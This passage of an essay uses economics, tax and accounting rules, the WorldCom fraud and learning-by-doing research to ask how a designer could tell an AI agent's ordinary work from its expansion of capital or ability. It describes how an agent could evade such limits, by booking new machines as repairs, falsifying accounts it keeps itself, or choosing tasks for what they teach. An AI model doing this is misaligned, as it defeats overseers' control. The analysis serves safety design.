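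Hicks then tried defining income as the highest level of weekly spending that a person could begin now and expect to keep up indefinitely. He corrected this for changing prices, but found no fully satisfactory way to measure them. A person can say on any given Monday which of two prospects he prefers, but in the end Hicks called it "a nonsense question" whether he prefers this Monday's prospect to next Monday's, because nobody ever gets to choose between them. He concluded that income and saving are useful concepts for businessmen but "bad tools, which break in our hands" for theorists.

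### Consumption and investment as the two terms of Q*

The definitions of income match the planner's equation closely. Take a planner that divides its output between consumption, which it enjoys now, and investment, which adds to its capital k. Let u be the utility of what it consumes and I its net investment, meaning additions to capital minus wear. The discount rate, rho, plays the part of gamma in continuous time, so over a short time dt the discount factor is 1 − rho × dt. On the best plan,

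V(k) = u × dt + (1 − rho × dt) × V(k + I × dt)

If V'(k) is the value of one more unit of capital, the investment raises V by about V'(k) × I × dt. Putting this into the equation, dropping the terms in dt² and cancelling V(k) from both sides leaves

rho × V(k) = u + V'(k) × I

The left side is the interest on the planner's value. It corresponds to Hicks's income, the amount the planner could draw while leaving that value unchanged. The right side is consumption plus the value of the change in capital, which is Haig–Simons income measured in utility.

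For the workshop, subtracting gamma × V* of the current state from both sides of the equation for the best action gives a daily version:

(1 − gamma) × V* = R + gamma × (change in V*)

| Situation | Best action | Consumption | Net investment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Build | 0 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Five machines | Build | 0 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Nine machines | Make clips | 9 | 0 | 9 |
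| No steel | Fetch | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Steel in hand | Bend | 1 | −0.47 | 0.53 |

Consumption here is the immediate reward, and net investment is the discounted change in V*. So the economist's split is the same as Shah's, and it groups fetching steel with building a machine. A shaping reward can also move value between consumption and net investment, as it did with Shah's split.

Economists avoid this problem by deciding in advance that consumption is what people want for its own sake. What counts as capital is still partly conventional. Pigou counted a hire firm's car as capital but not a private person's car, although he saw no difference in the work they gave a driver.

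Accountants and economists also add up investment over a year, so steel that the workshop fetches and uses within the year drops out of the total, as it did with longer time steps. This method still requires someone to choose the period. In Fisher's example, a weaving mill has twenty looms of evenly spread ages. One wears out each year and the owner replaces it, so the mill's capital stays constant even though the owner keeps buying looms.

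The first row of the table also shows a problem with "can consume". Income is 3.87, but one machine makes only one clip a day, so the owner could consume 3.87 on the first day only by borrowing against later clips. If nobody will lend to her, she can consume at most one clip and still have her one machine in the evening. The factory owner presumably meant this smaller figure in the order, and it depends on what the workshop can do without lenders.

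### Weitzman's result

Net national product is a country's consumption plus its net investment, valued at market prices. Paul Samuelson had argued that no such figure for current income could measure welfare, because welfare depends on all future consumption, which only a measure of wealth takes into account. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed that the two kinds of measure agree under special assumptions.

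Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short proof for a competitive economy in which capital produces both a consumption good and more capital. Utility is simply the amount consumed, C, and the market price of a unit of capital, p, takes the place of V'(k). The result is

C + p × I = rho × (present value of all consumption from now on)

The proof shows that net product grows at the rate rho × p × I, which is the interest on new investment, and then adds up that growth over the future. Intuitively, an economy whose consumption will stay constant forever needs no net investment, so its product equals its consumption. For consumption to grow, the economy has to add capital now, and p × I measures the growth to come.

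Weitzman and Löfgren (1997) conclude in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* that net product that also subtracts the depletion of environmental assets exactly measures an economy's "future power to consume", which is very close to attainable utility. This result holds only if technology doesn't improve merely with the passage of time, though they extend the theory to cover some such improvements.

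The workshop whose supplier delivers eight machines on the ninth morning shows why the condition matters. On the first day its V* is 44.4, so its income by the formula is 4.44. But it makes one clip and builds nothing that day, so its consumption plus net investment is only 1. The other 3.44 comes from the delivery getting a day closer. Leaving out this gain is an error when measuring welfare, but it could be an advantage when judging an agent, because the agent did nothing to cause it.

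### Keeping capital constant

Pigou needed a stricter account of capital because he wanted to measure the nation's yearly product after deducting what was needed to maintain its existing capital. He rejected keeping the money value of capital constant as the standard, because that value changes with the supply of money, interest rates and fashion, and a new electric plant can lower the value of a nearby gas plant. In his view, none of these changes mattered if the equipment was physically the same.

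Pigou also rejected replacing each item at its original cost. If a machine that cost £1,000 wears out when an unworn one would be worth £500, then £500 of new equipment makes up for the loss. If people no longer want what the machine makes, its wear causes no loss of value and requires no replacement. He therefore counted losses of value only when physical losses caused them. He included damage from ordinary fires and storms, as a risk of using houses and ships, but left out destruction by "act of God or the King's enemies".

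Friedrich Hayek, who had criticised this approach in 1935, replied to Pigou in 1941 with an example about investors who buy machines of equal cost that will physically last ten years. One expects to use his machine for all ten years. Another makes a fashion item and knows that his machine will be scrap after a year. If each sets aside only enough to cover a year's wear, the maker of the fashion item will have about a tenth of his capital left. Hayek thought that sensible owners try to secure a lasting income, so the amount they need to set aside depends on their expectations. In his view, nobody can tell from the equipment alone whether capital has stayed constant.

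This objection is strong for an owner working out how much he can safely spend, but less helpful for a designer who wants to limit an agent, because it makes the measure depend on the agent's expectations again. Fisher found that when an owner foresees everything, his capital always earns exactly the rate of interest, whatever the pattern of its payments. A colt may cost more than it earns in its first year and then work for fourteen, but the buyer's price already allows for that. This is the argument about perfect planners applied to commerce. Foresight removes what Hicks called windfalls, the gains and losses that an owner didn't expect.

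In 1942 Hicks proposed a compromise. At the end of the year, the owner works out what his original equipment would have been worth at the start if he had known what was coming, and compares that with what it is worth now. A surprise changes both figures, so it doesn't appear as a gain or loss for the year.

In the workshop example, this method handles the cases that the agent's own forecast got wrong. If the agent finds a second machine in a cupboard, the opening value goes up because the machine was there all along, and the find doesn't count as a gain. A machine that the agent builds counts as an addition, however confidently the agent planned it. The method works because it starts from a list of equipment, but it provides no rule for what belongs on the list.

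Keynes used another comparison, which resembles an inaction baseline. To find the cost of using equipment, he asked what it would have been worth if its owner had left it unused and spent the best amount on maintaining and improving it. In the workshop, the agent's best alternative to making a clip with its one machine is to build another machine. By Keynes's measure, making a clip worth 1 therefore costs 3.87, although the machine never wears out. If a penalty uses waiting as its baseline, the penalty for the same clip is zero.

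### What market prices add

In the planner's equation, a machine's value comes from what the planner intends to do with it, whereas its market price reflects the different goals of many buyers and sellers. For example, a machine that can make clips, hooks or springs will attract bids from people who want each of them.

This solves several earlier problems. Rewarding the agent for building machines doesn't change what the machines sell for. A price also weighs different uses against one another without a designer having to list goals. A rack of a hundred paints multiplied the workshop's options, but if customers don't care about the colour of their paperclips, nobody will pay much for the paints. The agent doesn't choose these weights, though they aren't neutral, because buyers with more money influence prices more.

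Prices can also separate equipment from plans. Suppose machines sell for ten clips each, which is what one machine would earn for a buyer who ran it forever and built nothing. By the ninth morning, the value of the machines on the floor has risen from 10 to 90 clips. A buyer of the whole business, including the agent and its plans, would have paid 38.7 clips on the first morning, because that price already includes the machines still to come. The stock market values companies in this second way. For a rule against expansion, valuing the equipment alone is more useful, because new machines add to that value however well the agent plans.

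### Where prices fail

The price of equipment can change even when the equipment doesn't. If the market's discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, a machine that makes one clip a day is worth 20 clips instead of 10. It also becomes worthwhile to own nineteen machines instead of nine, so the value of a fully built workshop rises from 90 clips to 380. Of this 290-clip increase, 90 comes from repricing the original nine machines and 200 from adding ten at the new price.

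Economists call this combination the Wicksell effect, after the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Its price part is the repricing of existing capital, and its real part is the change in physical quantities. How the increase divides between the two parts depends on which prices are used. At the old price, the ten new machines account for only 100 of the increase.

A rule that kept the value of capital constant could therefore force an agent to expand. Suppose it has one machine worth 20 clips, and the discount factor falls back to 0.9. The machine is now worth 10, so the agent would have to build a second one to restore the original value. Pigou's rule avoids this because it ignores changes in interest rates. A designer could do much the same by valuing all equipment at fixed prices. However, those prices would become less informative as the world changed, and new kinds of equipment would have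 no price.

Skill is harder to include in a measure of capital. Hicks could treat income from property as almost completely objective only by leaving out changes in people's earning power, or human capital. He pointed out that people don't usually put a capital value on earnings from work, since there is no slave market. Fisher's broadest definition of wealth includes human beings but doesn't supply a price for them. The short-sighted workshop agent became much more able when it learned to look further ahead, but an inventory taken that evening would have shown the same single machine.

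Influence often has no price either. A manager may gain a great deal from an official's trust or a rival's fear without buying anything he could sell. An agent could expand its abilities this way without adding to its equipment.

Finally, market prices are informative only while there are enough independent buyers and sellers. An agent that controlled nearly all the world's factories could set many of the prices in its own accounts. Prices are therefore most useful for judging ordinary purchases of machines and materials, and least reliable for judging the takeovers that worried Turner. Tarsney's rankings by power are most reliable for those takeovers.

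## How accountants separate repairs from improvements

Every business has to decide whether its spending was on repairs or improvements. In the United States, it can deduct the cost of a repair from its taxable income in the year it pays. It has to capitalise an improvement, which means recording the cost as an asset and deducting it gradually over several years. The total deduction is usually the same either way, so the tax question, much like Shah's, is whether a benefit comes now or later.

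### Betterment, restoration and adaptation

Until 2013, American businesses had to rely on decades of court rulings that often conflicted. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, then combined these rulings into one framework. According to the IRS's *Tangible property final regulations*, a guide to that framework, a business improves a piece of property if it does any of these things:

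- betters it, by fixing a material defect that it had when the business bought it, adding something material to it, or materially raising its capacity, efficiency, strength, quality or output;
- restores it, for example by replacing a major component or by making it work again after it has fallen into disrepair;
- adapts it to a use that doesn't fit the way the business ordinarily used it at first.

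Other work on the property is generally a repair. A shopkeeper who builds a loft for more selling space has bettered her shop. Bolting the frame to the foundations to protect against earthquakes is also a betterment, although it doesn't let her sell any more than before. Tuning a paperclip machine until it runs nine times as fast would be a betterment too, so this rule covers a kind of expansion that a protected count of machines missed.

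The IRS doesn't define "material". Some of its examples mention percentages, but it warns that these aren't a standard and tells businesses to use "common sense and reasonable judgment".

The tests also require a baseline for comparing the property. The IRS's *Guidance Regarding Deduction and Capitalization of Expenditures Related to Tangible Property*, which introduced a temporary version of the rules in 2011, describes how courts had distinguished work that puts property into working condition from work that keeps it there. The courts compared the property after the work with its condition before the problem arose. By that comparison, as by the factory owner's, a new belt doesn't improve a machine.

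The classification also depends on the property's condition when the present owner bought it. If an underground storage tank had already contaminated the land by then, cleaning it up is an improvement. If the leak started after the purchase, the same work could be a repair.

### What counts as one piece of property

Whether a part is a major component depends on the larger thing it belongs to, which the tax rules call the unit of property. For most equipment, the unit is all the parts that have to go into service together, so a locomotive is one unit, but a laptop and a printer are two.

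The rules divide factory equipment further, into parts that each perform a "discrete and major function". In the regulation's power plant example (IRS, 2020), the boiler, the turbine and the generator are separate units, but the turbine's blades are not. If the whole plant were one unit, replacing a smaller machine might pass as a repair to the plant. Tax Notes (2013) warned that the IRS and taxpayers might disagree about what "discrete and major" means.

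The division also depends on the kind of business. In another of the regulation's examples, a restaurant has a large machine that cooks tortillas on a sort of assembly line. The machine is a single unit because the restaurant isn't carrying out an industrial process. The same machine in a tortilla factory would presumably be several units.

The same physical work can count as a repair or an improvement, depending on what the owner claims on her taxes. Suppose an owner replaces the leaking shingles on her roof with new ones of similar quality. The regulation treats this as a repair. But if she also claims a tax loss for the old shingles, the work becomes a restoration, and she has to capitalise the cost of the new ones. This makes sense for tax, since otherwise she could deduct both the undepreciated cost of the old shingles and the full cost of the new ones in the same year.

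### Routine maintenance and small sums

A business can skip most of these tests for routine maintenance, which is recurring work that keeps property in its ordinary working condition. Work on a machine qualifies only if the business reasonably expected, when it first put the machine into service, to do that work more than once during the machine's class life, the number of years that the tax rules assign to that type of equipment. For buildings, the period is ten years. Routine maintenance can include replacing a major component, but it never includes a betterment.

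Like Hayek's view of maintaining capital, this rule depends on what the owner expects. But the IRS checks those expectations against industry practice, the manufacturer's recommendations and the owner's experience with similar equipment, all of which an outsider can look up without trusting the owner's forecast.

Under the rules, supplies include fuel that a business expects to use up within twelve months, items that last twelve months or less, and anything that costs $200 or less. A business can also choose to deduct larger purchases immediately if it treats them the same way in its own books. The limit is $2,500 per item or invoice, or $5,000 if the business has audited accounts or something similar.

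The steel in the workshop is inventory, so accountants count its cost as part of the cost of the clips that the agent makes from it. A machine is equipment, and the business generally has to capitalise it if it costs more than the small-sum limits. Accountants can therefore separate fetching steel from building a machine without knowing the agent's plans, by looking at what each item is for and how long it will last. Most of the measures based on attainable reward could not separate the two.

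The small-sum rules spare businesses from depreciating inexpensive items such as staplers, but they would leave a large gap in a rule against expansion. If a paperclip machine cost $200, an agent could buy ten thousand of them and record every one as a supply. The regulation does add up related payments for improving a single unit, even if they fall in different years, which would help to catch an agent that upgraded one machine in a hundred small stages. It would not catch the purchase of ten thousand machines, because each machine is a separate unit.

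### The international standard

Companies in many countries follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (IAS 16; 2003, with amendments up to 2020) when they report to investors. The standard leaves more to companies' judgement than the American tax rules do, including what counts as one item.

Under IAS 16, the cost of day-to-day servicing is an expense. But if an airline replaces the seats in an aircraft, it adds the cost of the new seats to the value of the aircraft and subtracts the remaining value of the old ones. The airline's capital therefore grows only to the extent that the new seats are worth more than what remained of the old ones. The cost of a major safety inspection is also an asset under IAS 16 if the aircraft needs the inspection to keep flying, even if the inspectors replace nothing. Under American tax rules, replacing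 the seats could count as routine maintenance, which the airline would deduct at once.

The IASB, the board that writes the standard, once considered a separate principle for money that companies spend on equipment they already own. It dropped the idea after respondents pointed out that companies would capitalise ordinary repairs. This looks like a version of Shah's problem, since servicing a machine brings benefits later, just as buying one does. The board solved it by explicitly excluding day-to-day servicing.

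### A one-year rule, and a line that moves

Government statisticians need a similar distinction to measure a country's investment. DBnomics' *Annual GFCF by asset* (2025), a table of investment data, defines fixed assets as goods and services used in production for more than one year. The one-year cutoff is as arbitrary as Fisher's seventeen days, but it is convenient for statisticians, who publish annual accounts.

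National accountants have also changed what they count as investment. The 2008 edition of their international manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA), added research and development and, controversially, military weapon systems (van de Ven, 2022). Statisticians had previously treated a company's research as a running cost, like its electricity, although the laboratories did the same work before and after the change.

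This is relevant to Shah's question about how anyone could work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. The older rule treated most of a cancer laboratory's work as operating, but the newer one treats nearly all of its research as adding to capital, so a ban on adding capital would shut the laboratory down.

The latest edition also applies this distinction to data. In its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), the UN Economic and Social Council recommended that countries adopt the edition as the international standard. Singh (2025) explains that the 2008 edition counted databases as assets but left out the information in them. The 2025 edition makes data itself a fixed asset if producers use it for more than a year. The data must be digital, so a customer list in a paper notebook can't count as capital.

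Putting this into practice is slow. *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025) reports that Canada has been estimating the value of its data since 2019 and has already revised its method. The UN Statistics Division's *Consolidated List of Recommendations* notes that the SNA doesn't have the force of law, so no country has to comply.

### The factory manager's questions

These rules can answer most of the questions Shah raised about the factory owner's order.

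Buying a new factory is the clearest case, and all three systems treat the factory as capital. National accounts, however, subtract what one firm sells from what another buys, so an agent that bought every existing factory in a country would add almost nothing to that country's investment. The purchases would show up only in the agent's own accounts.

Replacing a machine's worn belt is an expense for tax purposes, because it is routine and returns the machine to its earlier condition. Larger jobs are harder to classify. A new motor might count as an improvement, because the motor might be a major component. If the manager let a machine rust until it stopped working, getting it running again would be a restoration, which also counts as an improvement.

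When the manager extends working hours, he pays more wages but acquires no lasting property, so this is not an addition to capital. IAS 16 also excludes the costs of using a machine from its recorded value. The treatment is the same however many extra clips the workers make, and whether or not the manager forced them to stay. Under this rule, an agent could double its output by running a second shift without adding to its capital.

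**Better steel.** Buying better steel is clearly not an improvement, because the manager is paying for material that will soon become paperclips and the machines stay as they were. The betterment test does mention quality and output, but it applies only to work on the property itself. If he had to modify the machines to take the new steel, the modification might count as an improvement.

Accounting has no settled answer for propaganda. The American rules described above and IAS 16 cover only tangible property, so they don't apply to a publicity campaign. The UN Statistics Division lists marketing assets, which include brand names, among the areas where the 2025 SNA recognises more produced assets. A campaign that created a valuable brand might therefore count as investment, but it is unclear how statisticians would classify a population that had been persuaded to give away its paperclips.

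The rules clearly settle the ordinary version of every case except propaganda, which is a better result than Shah's questions suggested. They show that people can use a distinction every day even if it doesn't match any natural division. But accountants can tolerate some arbitrary answers because their mistakes usually do little harm. A business that wrongly deducts the cost of a new roof has paid some tax too late, and the IRS can correct that. If a designer wrongly classifies an agent's expansion as maintenance, however, the agent may end up with factories that nobody can take away from it.

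### WorldCom

A business would rather call its spending a repair if it wants to pay less tax this year, but an improvement if it wants to impress investors, because capitalising a cost makes this year's profit look higher.

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, did this on a large scale. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by a special committee of the company's board, found that WorldCom made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries from 1999 to 2002. More than $7 billion of this came from understating line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. At first, the company understated them mainly by drawing down money it had set aside for future bills. When little of that remained, it began recording line costs as assets, about $3.5 billion of them in five quarters.

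In three of those quarters, this turned a loss into a profit (figures in millions of dollars before tax):

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | Profit reported | Result without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2001 | 560 | 159 | −401 |
| Fourth quarter of 2001 | 841 | 401 | −440 |
| First quarter of 2002 | 818 | 240 | −578 |

WorldCom had leased far more network capacity than its customers were using. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, defended the entries by arguing that the company should record the cost of the spare capacity only when that capacity started to bring in revenue. The Congressional Research Service noted press reports that he had tried to justify the payments as a cost of obtaining customers, which accounting rules sometimes allow companies to capitalise. Some directors who weren't accountants found his case reasonable.

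The committee concluded that these were clearly ongoing operating costs and should not have been capitalised. The amounts capitalised didn't match the unused capacity either. Their only consistent effect was to keep reported line costs at about 42 percent of revenue, when the true figure was typically above 50 percent. In July 2000, an employee had suggested capitalising the spare capacity, but two senior accountants rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the rules. Both were still in charge of the accounts when the company did it anyway the following year.

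The rule was clear enough, but it had no effect until someone checked the entries. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, relied heavily on what senior managers said. WorldCom repeatedly refused to let it see the computerised ledger, and Andersen didn't report this to the directors responsible for the audit. In 2002, WorldCom's own internal auditors continued a review that Sullivan had asked them to postpone. One of them got access to the ledger and quickly found the entries, because they were very large round numbers. David Myers, the controller, admitted that he had no documents to support them. WorldCom announced the problem on June 25, 2002, and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

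The auditors could catch WorldCom because a real purchase of equipment leaves evidence outside the accounts, such as an authorisation, a supplier's bill and the equipment itself. The people running the network could also see a gap that the false entries had created. WorldCom had told analysts to expect about $5 billion of capital spending in 2002, while Sullivan was telling the department that did nearly all of the spending to keep to $2.4 billion.

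An agent ordered not to expand would have the taxpayer's incentive rather than WorldCom's. It would benefit from recording new machines as repairs or leaving them out of the accounts. WorldCom's auditors could start from suspicious entries and ask for evidence that the assets existed. An auditor checking this agent would have to look for machines missing from the accounts, so she would need to inspect the workshop as well as the books. She might also get less help from insiders. Sullivan needed the cooperation of many employees, and some refused to make the entries, but an agent that both ran the workshop and kept its accounts could falsify them alone.

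## When using an ability also increases it

Accountants classify payments, so they can miss a gain in ability that nobody pays for separately. An aircraft factory pays its workers to build aircraft, but as they build, they also learn to build faster. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for fifteen years, yet its output per hour of work rose by about 2 percent a year, or roughly a third in all. Economists call this learning by doing, and it is a problem for any rule that allows some acts and forbids others, because the same act can both use an ability and increase it.

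### Aircraft and batteries

In 1936, the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright plotted the labour that went into each aircraft against its place in the production run. Geanakoplos reports in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that the hours needed for the Nth airframe were proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the hours by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a reduction of about 20 percent. On this curve, the eighth airframe takes half as long as the first, and the thousandth takes a tenth as long.

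Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve. Wright's explanations included both the workers' growing skill and extra tooling that let the factory use less skilled workers. Tooling is equipment, so some of the saving came from ordinary investment.

Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* studies the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber. Each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 by August 1944. A simple fit to the data gives a saving of 27.9 percent per doubling. But monthly output had also risen from five aircraft to a peak of 362, and a larger factory can divide its work more finely. Mishina explains that learning and scale are very hard to separate when both grow together. When Boeing cut production in late 1944, the hours per airframe rose to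 21,357 even though the plant's total experience was still growing, which suggests that experience wasn't the only cause of the earlier savings.

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, separated the two for electric car batteries. They inferred battery costs from car prices and a model of how firms set those prices. Efficient firms sell more and so gain more experience, which can make experience look more useful than it is. Barwick and colleagues therefore used differences in government subsidies. A supplier whose batteries went into heavily subsidised cars gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its efficiency.

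Barwick and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that each doubling of a firm's experience cut its costs by 7.5 percent, after allowing for scale, input costs and technical progress across the industry. The current version of their study gives 9.2 percent. Both estimates are well below Wright's 20 percent, but even at 7.5 percent, learning explained over a third of the fall in battery costs from 2013 to 2020.

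*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1971; first published in 1962) built this kind of learning into a theory of economic growth. Arrow measured experience by the total investment firms had made so far, and productivity rose with experience. In the model, firms invest in order to produce, and learning is a by-product.

### A workshop that improves with practice

Suppose the paperclip workshop has one machine, free materials and no way to build another. The agent makes one clip on its first day of work. Each day it makes clips, it learns to make one more per day, up to nine. It learns nothing by waiting. Gamma is still 0.9.

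V* is 61.3 at the start and 67.0 after one day's work. Making the first clip is worth 6.13 more than waiting, with 1 coming from the clip itself and 5.13 from the learning. Turner's final penalty for making clips was zero when the work taught the agent nothing, but here it is 0.93 lambda for the first clip. This agent has only ever made paperclips, yet an outright ban on acts that raise attainable reward would leave it able only to wait.

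### Steering and probing

The same overlap appears in a different form in control engineering. A controller is a device, such as an autopilot, that keeps a system on target. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that when it is uncertain how a system will respond, the best control signals tend to both steer the system and test it. He called this dual control.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. A controller wants to keep a position x at zero, and at each step it applies a push u:

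next x = a × x + b × u + noise

It knows a but is unsure of b, which is how strongly the system responds to a push. Every push moves x, and the movement also reveals something about b. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the controller's uncertainty about b has a variance of v, then after the push the uncertainty is

v / (u² × v + 1)

The controller therefore learns more from a harder push. If v is 98, a push of 0.01 leaves it at 97, while a push of 0.5 lowers it to 3.8. Because u appears in both equations, there is no separate act of testing that a designer could forbid.

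A controller that looks only one step ahead never probes, or acts in order to learn, because it has no later step in which to use the knowledge. Klenske and Hennig show that probing can begin once it looks two steps ahead. However, Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes a standard class of problems, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, in which the controller gains nothing by probing because its actions don't affect how much it will learn. Whether steering and probing overlap therefore depends on the system as well as the planner.

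Even when using an ability also increases it, an engineer can measure the two effects separately. The 2022 paper *Multi-step dual control for exploration and exploitation in autonomous search* concerns a vehicle looking for a source whose location it doesn't know. Its method penalizes each planned movement both for how far it would leave the vehicle from its best guess of the location and for how uncertain that guess would still be.

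### A choice with two pulls

The value of learning is easiest to calculate in a gambling problem. An agent has two pulls to divide between two slot machines, and it values a later payout as much as an earlier one. The known machine pays 0.5 on average. The unknown machine pays either 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

The first pull is worth 0.5 on either machine. If the agent starts with the known machine, it learns nothing useful, and the second pull is also worth 0.5, for a total of 1.0.

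Suppose it starts with the unknown machine. Half the time the machine pays, which raises the agent's estimate of its chance of paying to 2/3, so the agent pulls it again. The other half of the time the estimate drops to 1/3, and the agent switches to the known machine. On average, the second pull is worth

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12 = 0.583

The total is 1.083. The extra 0.083 is the value of what the agent learned from the first pull. The two opening pulls earn the same immediate reward on average and leave both slot machines as they were, so they differ only in what the agent knows afterwards.

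### Knowledge as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive model handles such problems by including the agent's knowledge in the state. Each state combines the physical situation with everything the agent has observed so far, which the agent uses to work out the odds of what it doesn't know. Learning then moves the agent from one state to another, just as fetching steel does, and the usual equation for Q* applies. In the gambling problem, Q* is 0.5 + 0.583 for the unknown machine and 0.5 + 0.5 for the known one. Pulling the unknown machine is therefore the best action, so the agent needs no special drive to explore.

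In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or crawl to a nearby bush, which takes 5 in effort and has richer food one time in ten. If the caterpillar is patient enough, the best plan is to check the bush and return to the weed if the richer food isn't there. They write that the best policy in such a model must "plan through its own learning".

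They divide the value of a state into two parts:

V*(situation, what the agent knows now) = V*(situation, what it knew at the start) + value of information

The middle term is called the value of opportunity. With one pull left, the gambler's opportunity is worth 0.5. The information is worth 0.167 if the unknown machine has just paid and nothing if it hasn't, for an average of 0.083. Watching random static on a television also gives the agent new observations, but they are worth nothing if they can't help it earn more.

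The value of information calculated from a single result is easy to misread because it mixes learning with luck. Suppose the agent had no known machine to switch to. After a first pull that paid nothing, the last pull would be worth 0.333 instead of 0.5, so the value of information would be −0.167. After a payout, it would be +0.167. The average would be zero because the agent would have no decision left to improve.

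This comparison with the agent's starting knowledge picks up a gain that its own forecast, which already included the 1.083, would miss.

The division depends on how the designer writes the reward, as the split between immediate reward and later value did. Lidayan and colleagues extend the shaping theorem to potentials based on everything the agent has observed and prove that rewards of this form never change which way of learning is best. If the potential is the value of information, pulling the unknown machine first earns an immediate average of 0.583, and the second pull earns 0.5 regardless of the first result, so a greedy agent would explore too.

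### Splitting an act's effects

One could try to rescue the line between exercise and expansion by sorting effects instead of acts. If waiting earns nothing and changes nothing, an act's advantage over waiting is the sum of:

- its present reward;
- gamma × the value added by the new physical position, given what the agent already knew;
- gamma × the value added by the new knowledge, in that new position.

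For the workshops, this gives:

| Act | Present reward | Change in position | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, one machine | 0 | 3.87 | 0 |
| Fetch steel | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Bend steel | 1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| First clip, where practice teaches | 1 | 0 | 5.13 |

The last row describes the practising agent better than labelling the whole act "exercise" or "expansion" would, because a designer can accept the 1 and object to the 5.13.

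Robots in a warehouse can have all three effects at once. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models a firm that installs robots and earns revenue from them in the first period. In the second period, the firm still has those robots, and the data it has collected makes its robots more productive.

The split has weaknesses, though. It still treats fetching steel and building a machine alike, since both change the agent's position. It likewise counts both reading today's orders and learning a new trade as gains in knowledge, although the orders are no longer useful by evening, much as the steel gets used up. The table also counts skill as knowledge, but Sutton and Barto, who treat a robot's motors as part of its environment, might count physical skill as part of the agent's position.

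When an act changes both position and knowledge, the split can depend on which the designer changes first. Suppose an agent buys an unfamiliar press that comes with training, and the purchase raises the workshop's value from 10 to 40. Neither the press nor the training is useful without the other. The formula changes position first, which adds nothing, so it credits all 30 to knowledge. If it changed knowledge first, it would credit all 30 to position. Economists had similar trouble dividing a rise in the value of capital between new machines and new prices. A designer can avoid the choice by adding the two columns together, but their sum is later value, so the split would be the same as Shah's.

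### Whether a ban would forbid practice

A ban on every act that increases ability would forbid practice and any work that teaches the agent something. A narrower ban could cover only acts that earn nothing and are done to learn, such as making trial clips out of scrap wire. The agent in the practising workshop would obey this rule and still be making nine clips a day by its ninth day.

A designer might tolerate gains from practice because they shrink with repetition. On Wright's curve, the labour per airframe halves within seven airframes of the first, but halving it again from its level at the thousandth takes another 7,000. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow concluded from psychologists' work that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. An agent restricted to routine tasks should therefore gain much less than one whose work keeps changing, although the restriction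 would also keep it from doing anything new.

Sometimes learning requires an extra step that a designer can forbid without forbidding use of the ability. In Tong and Manea's model, robots produce data while they work, but they improve only after somebody processes the data between the two periods and updates the technology. The owner could skip the update and keep the robots working. But preventing Feldbaum's controller from learning would mean stopping it from updating its estimate of b, which it needs to steer well.

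### Tasks chosen for what they teach

A rule that lets an agent gain ability as a side effect of work has a loophole, because the agent can choose its work for those gains. Suppose a workshop has a long queue of orders that all pay the same. An agent could always pick an order that requires an unfamiliar technique. It would fill a real order at the normal price every day, and after a year it might have learned dozens of trades.

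Firms have the same incentive. In Tong and Manea's equations, the data adds to the return on each robot, so a firm that learns from its robots has a reason to install more than their output alone would justify. The extra robots do ordinary work, so an inspector watching one couldn't tell whether it was installed for its output or its data.

One test is whether the agent would have chosen the same task if it had expected to learn nothing from it. Suppose the known slot machine pays 0.52 instead of 0.5. Starting with the unknown one gives up 0.02 on the first pull but raises the total from 1.04 to 1.093. Without the learning, the agent would have chosen the known machine, so the test shows that it chose the unknown one in order to learn. The agent would still start with the unknown machine as long as the known one paid less than about 0.556.

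When both machines pay 0.5, the test can't distinguish an agent that explores on purpose from one that ignores learning, because the second agent could choose either machine. The designer could make the agent break ties at random. It could then no longer choose between tied machines, but it would still do some learning.

### Learning only by accident

The designer could apply the test in advance by protecting the agent's knowledge, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt protected other variables. The agent would update its beliefs after each observation but plan as if they would never change. Tse draws the same distinction, calling learning "deliberate" if the controller plans for it and "accidental" if it doesn't.

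In the practising workshop, this doesn't reduce the agent's output. The agent expects to make one clip a day forever, so it scores making clips at 10 and waiting at 9. It makes clips, and its skill improves anyway. The protection therefore doesn't help a designer who is worried about what the agent could do with its new skill.

If the agent starts out ignorant, protection can stop it from working at all. For example, suppose Klenske and Hennig's controller starts at position 1, with a = 1 and equal costs for distance from the target and for effort. If b is known to be 1, the controller pushes back with a force of 0.5. If 1 is only the best estimate, with a variance of 98, and the controller ignores future learning, its best push is 0.01. That push barely moves the system and only reduces the variance to 97, so the controller has almost as much reason to hold back next time. Engineers call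 this the turn-off phenomenon, and in the extreme case the controller never learns or acts.

The same restriction would severely limit the agent in Shah's question about cancer. An experiment that treats no patients is valuable only for what the researcher learns, so an agent with protected knowledge would score it no higher than doing nothing. The designer could let the agent plan to answer particular questions, such as whether a drug shrinks tumours, but she would have to list them in advance, which is difficult in research because one answer often determines the next question.
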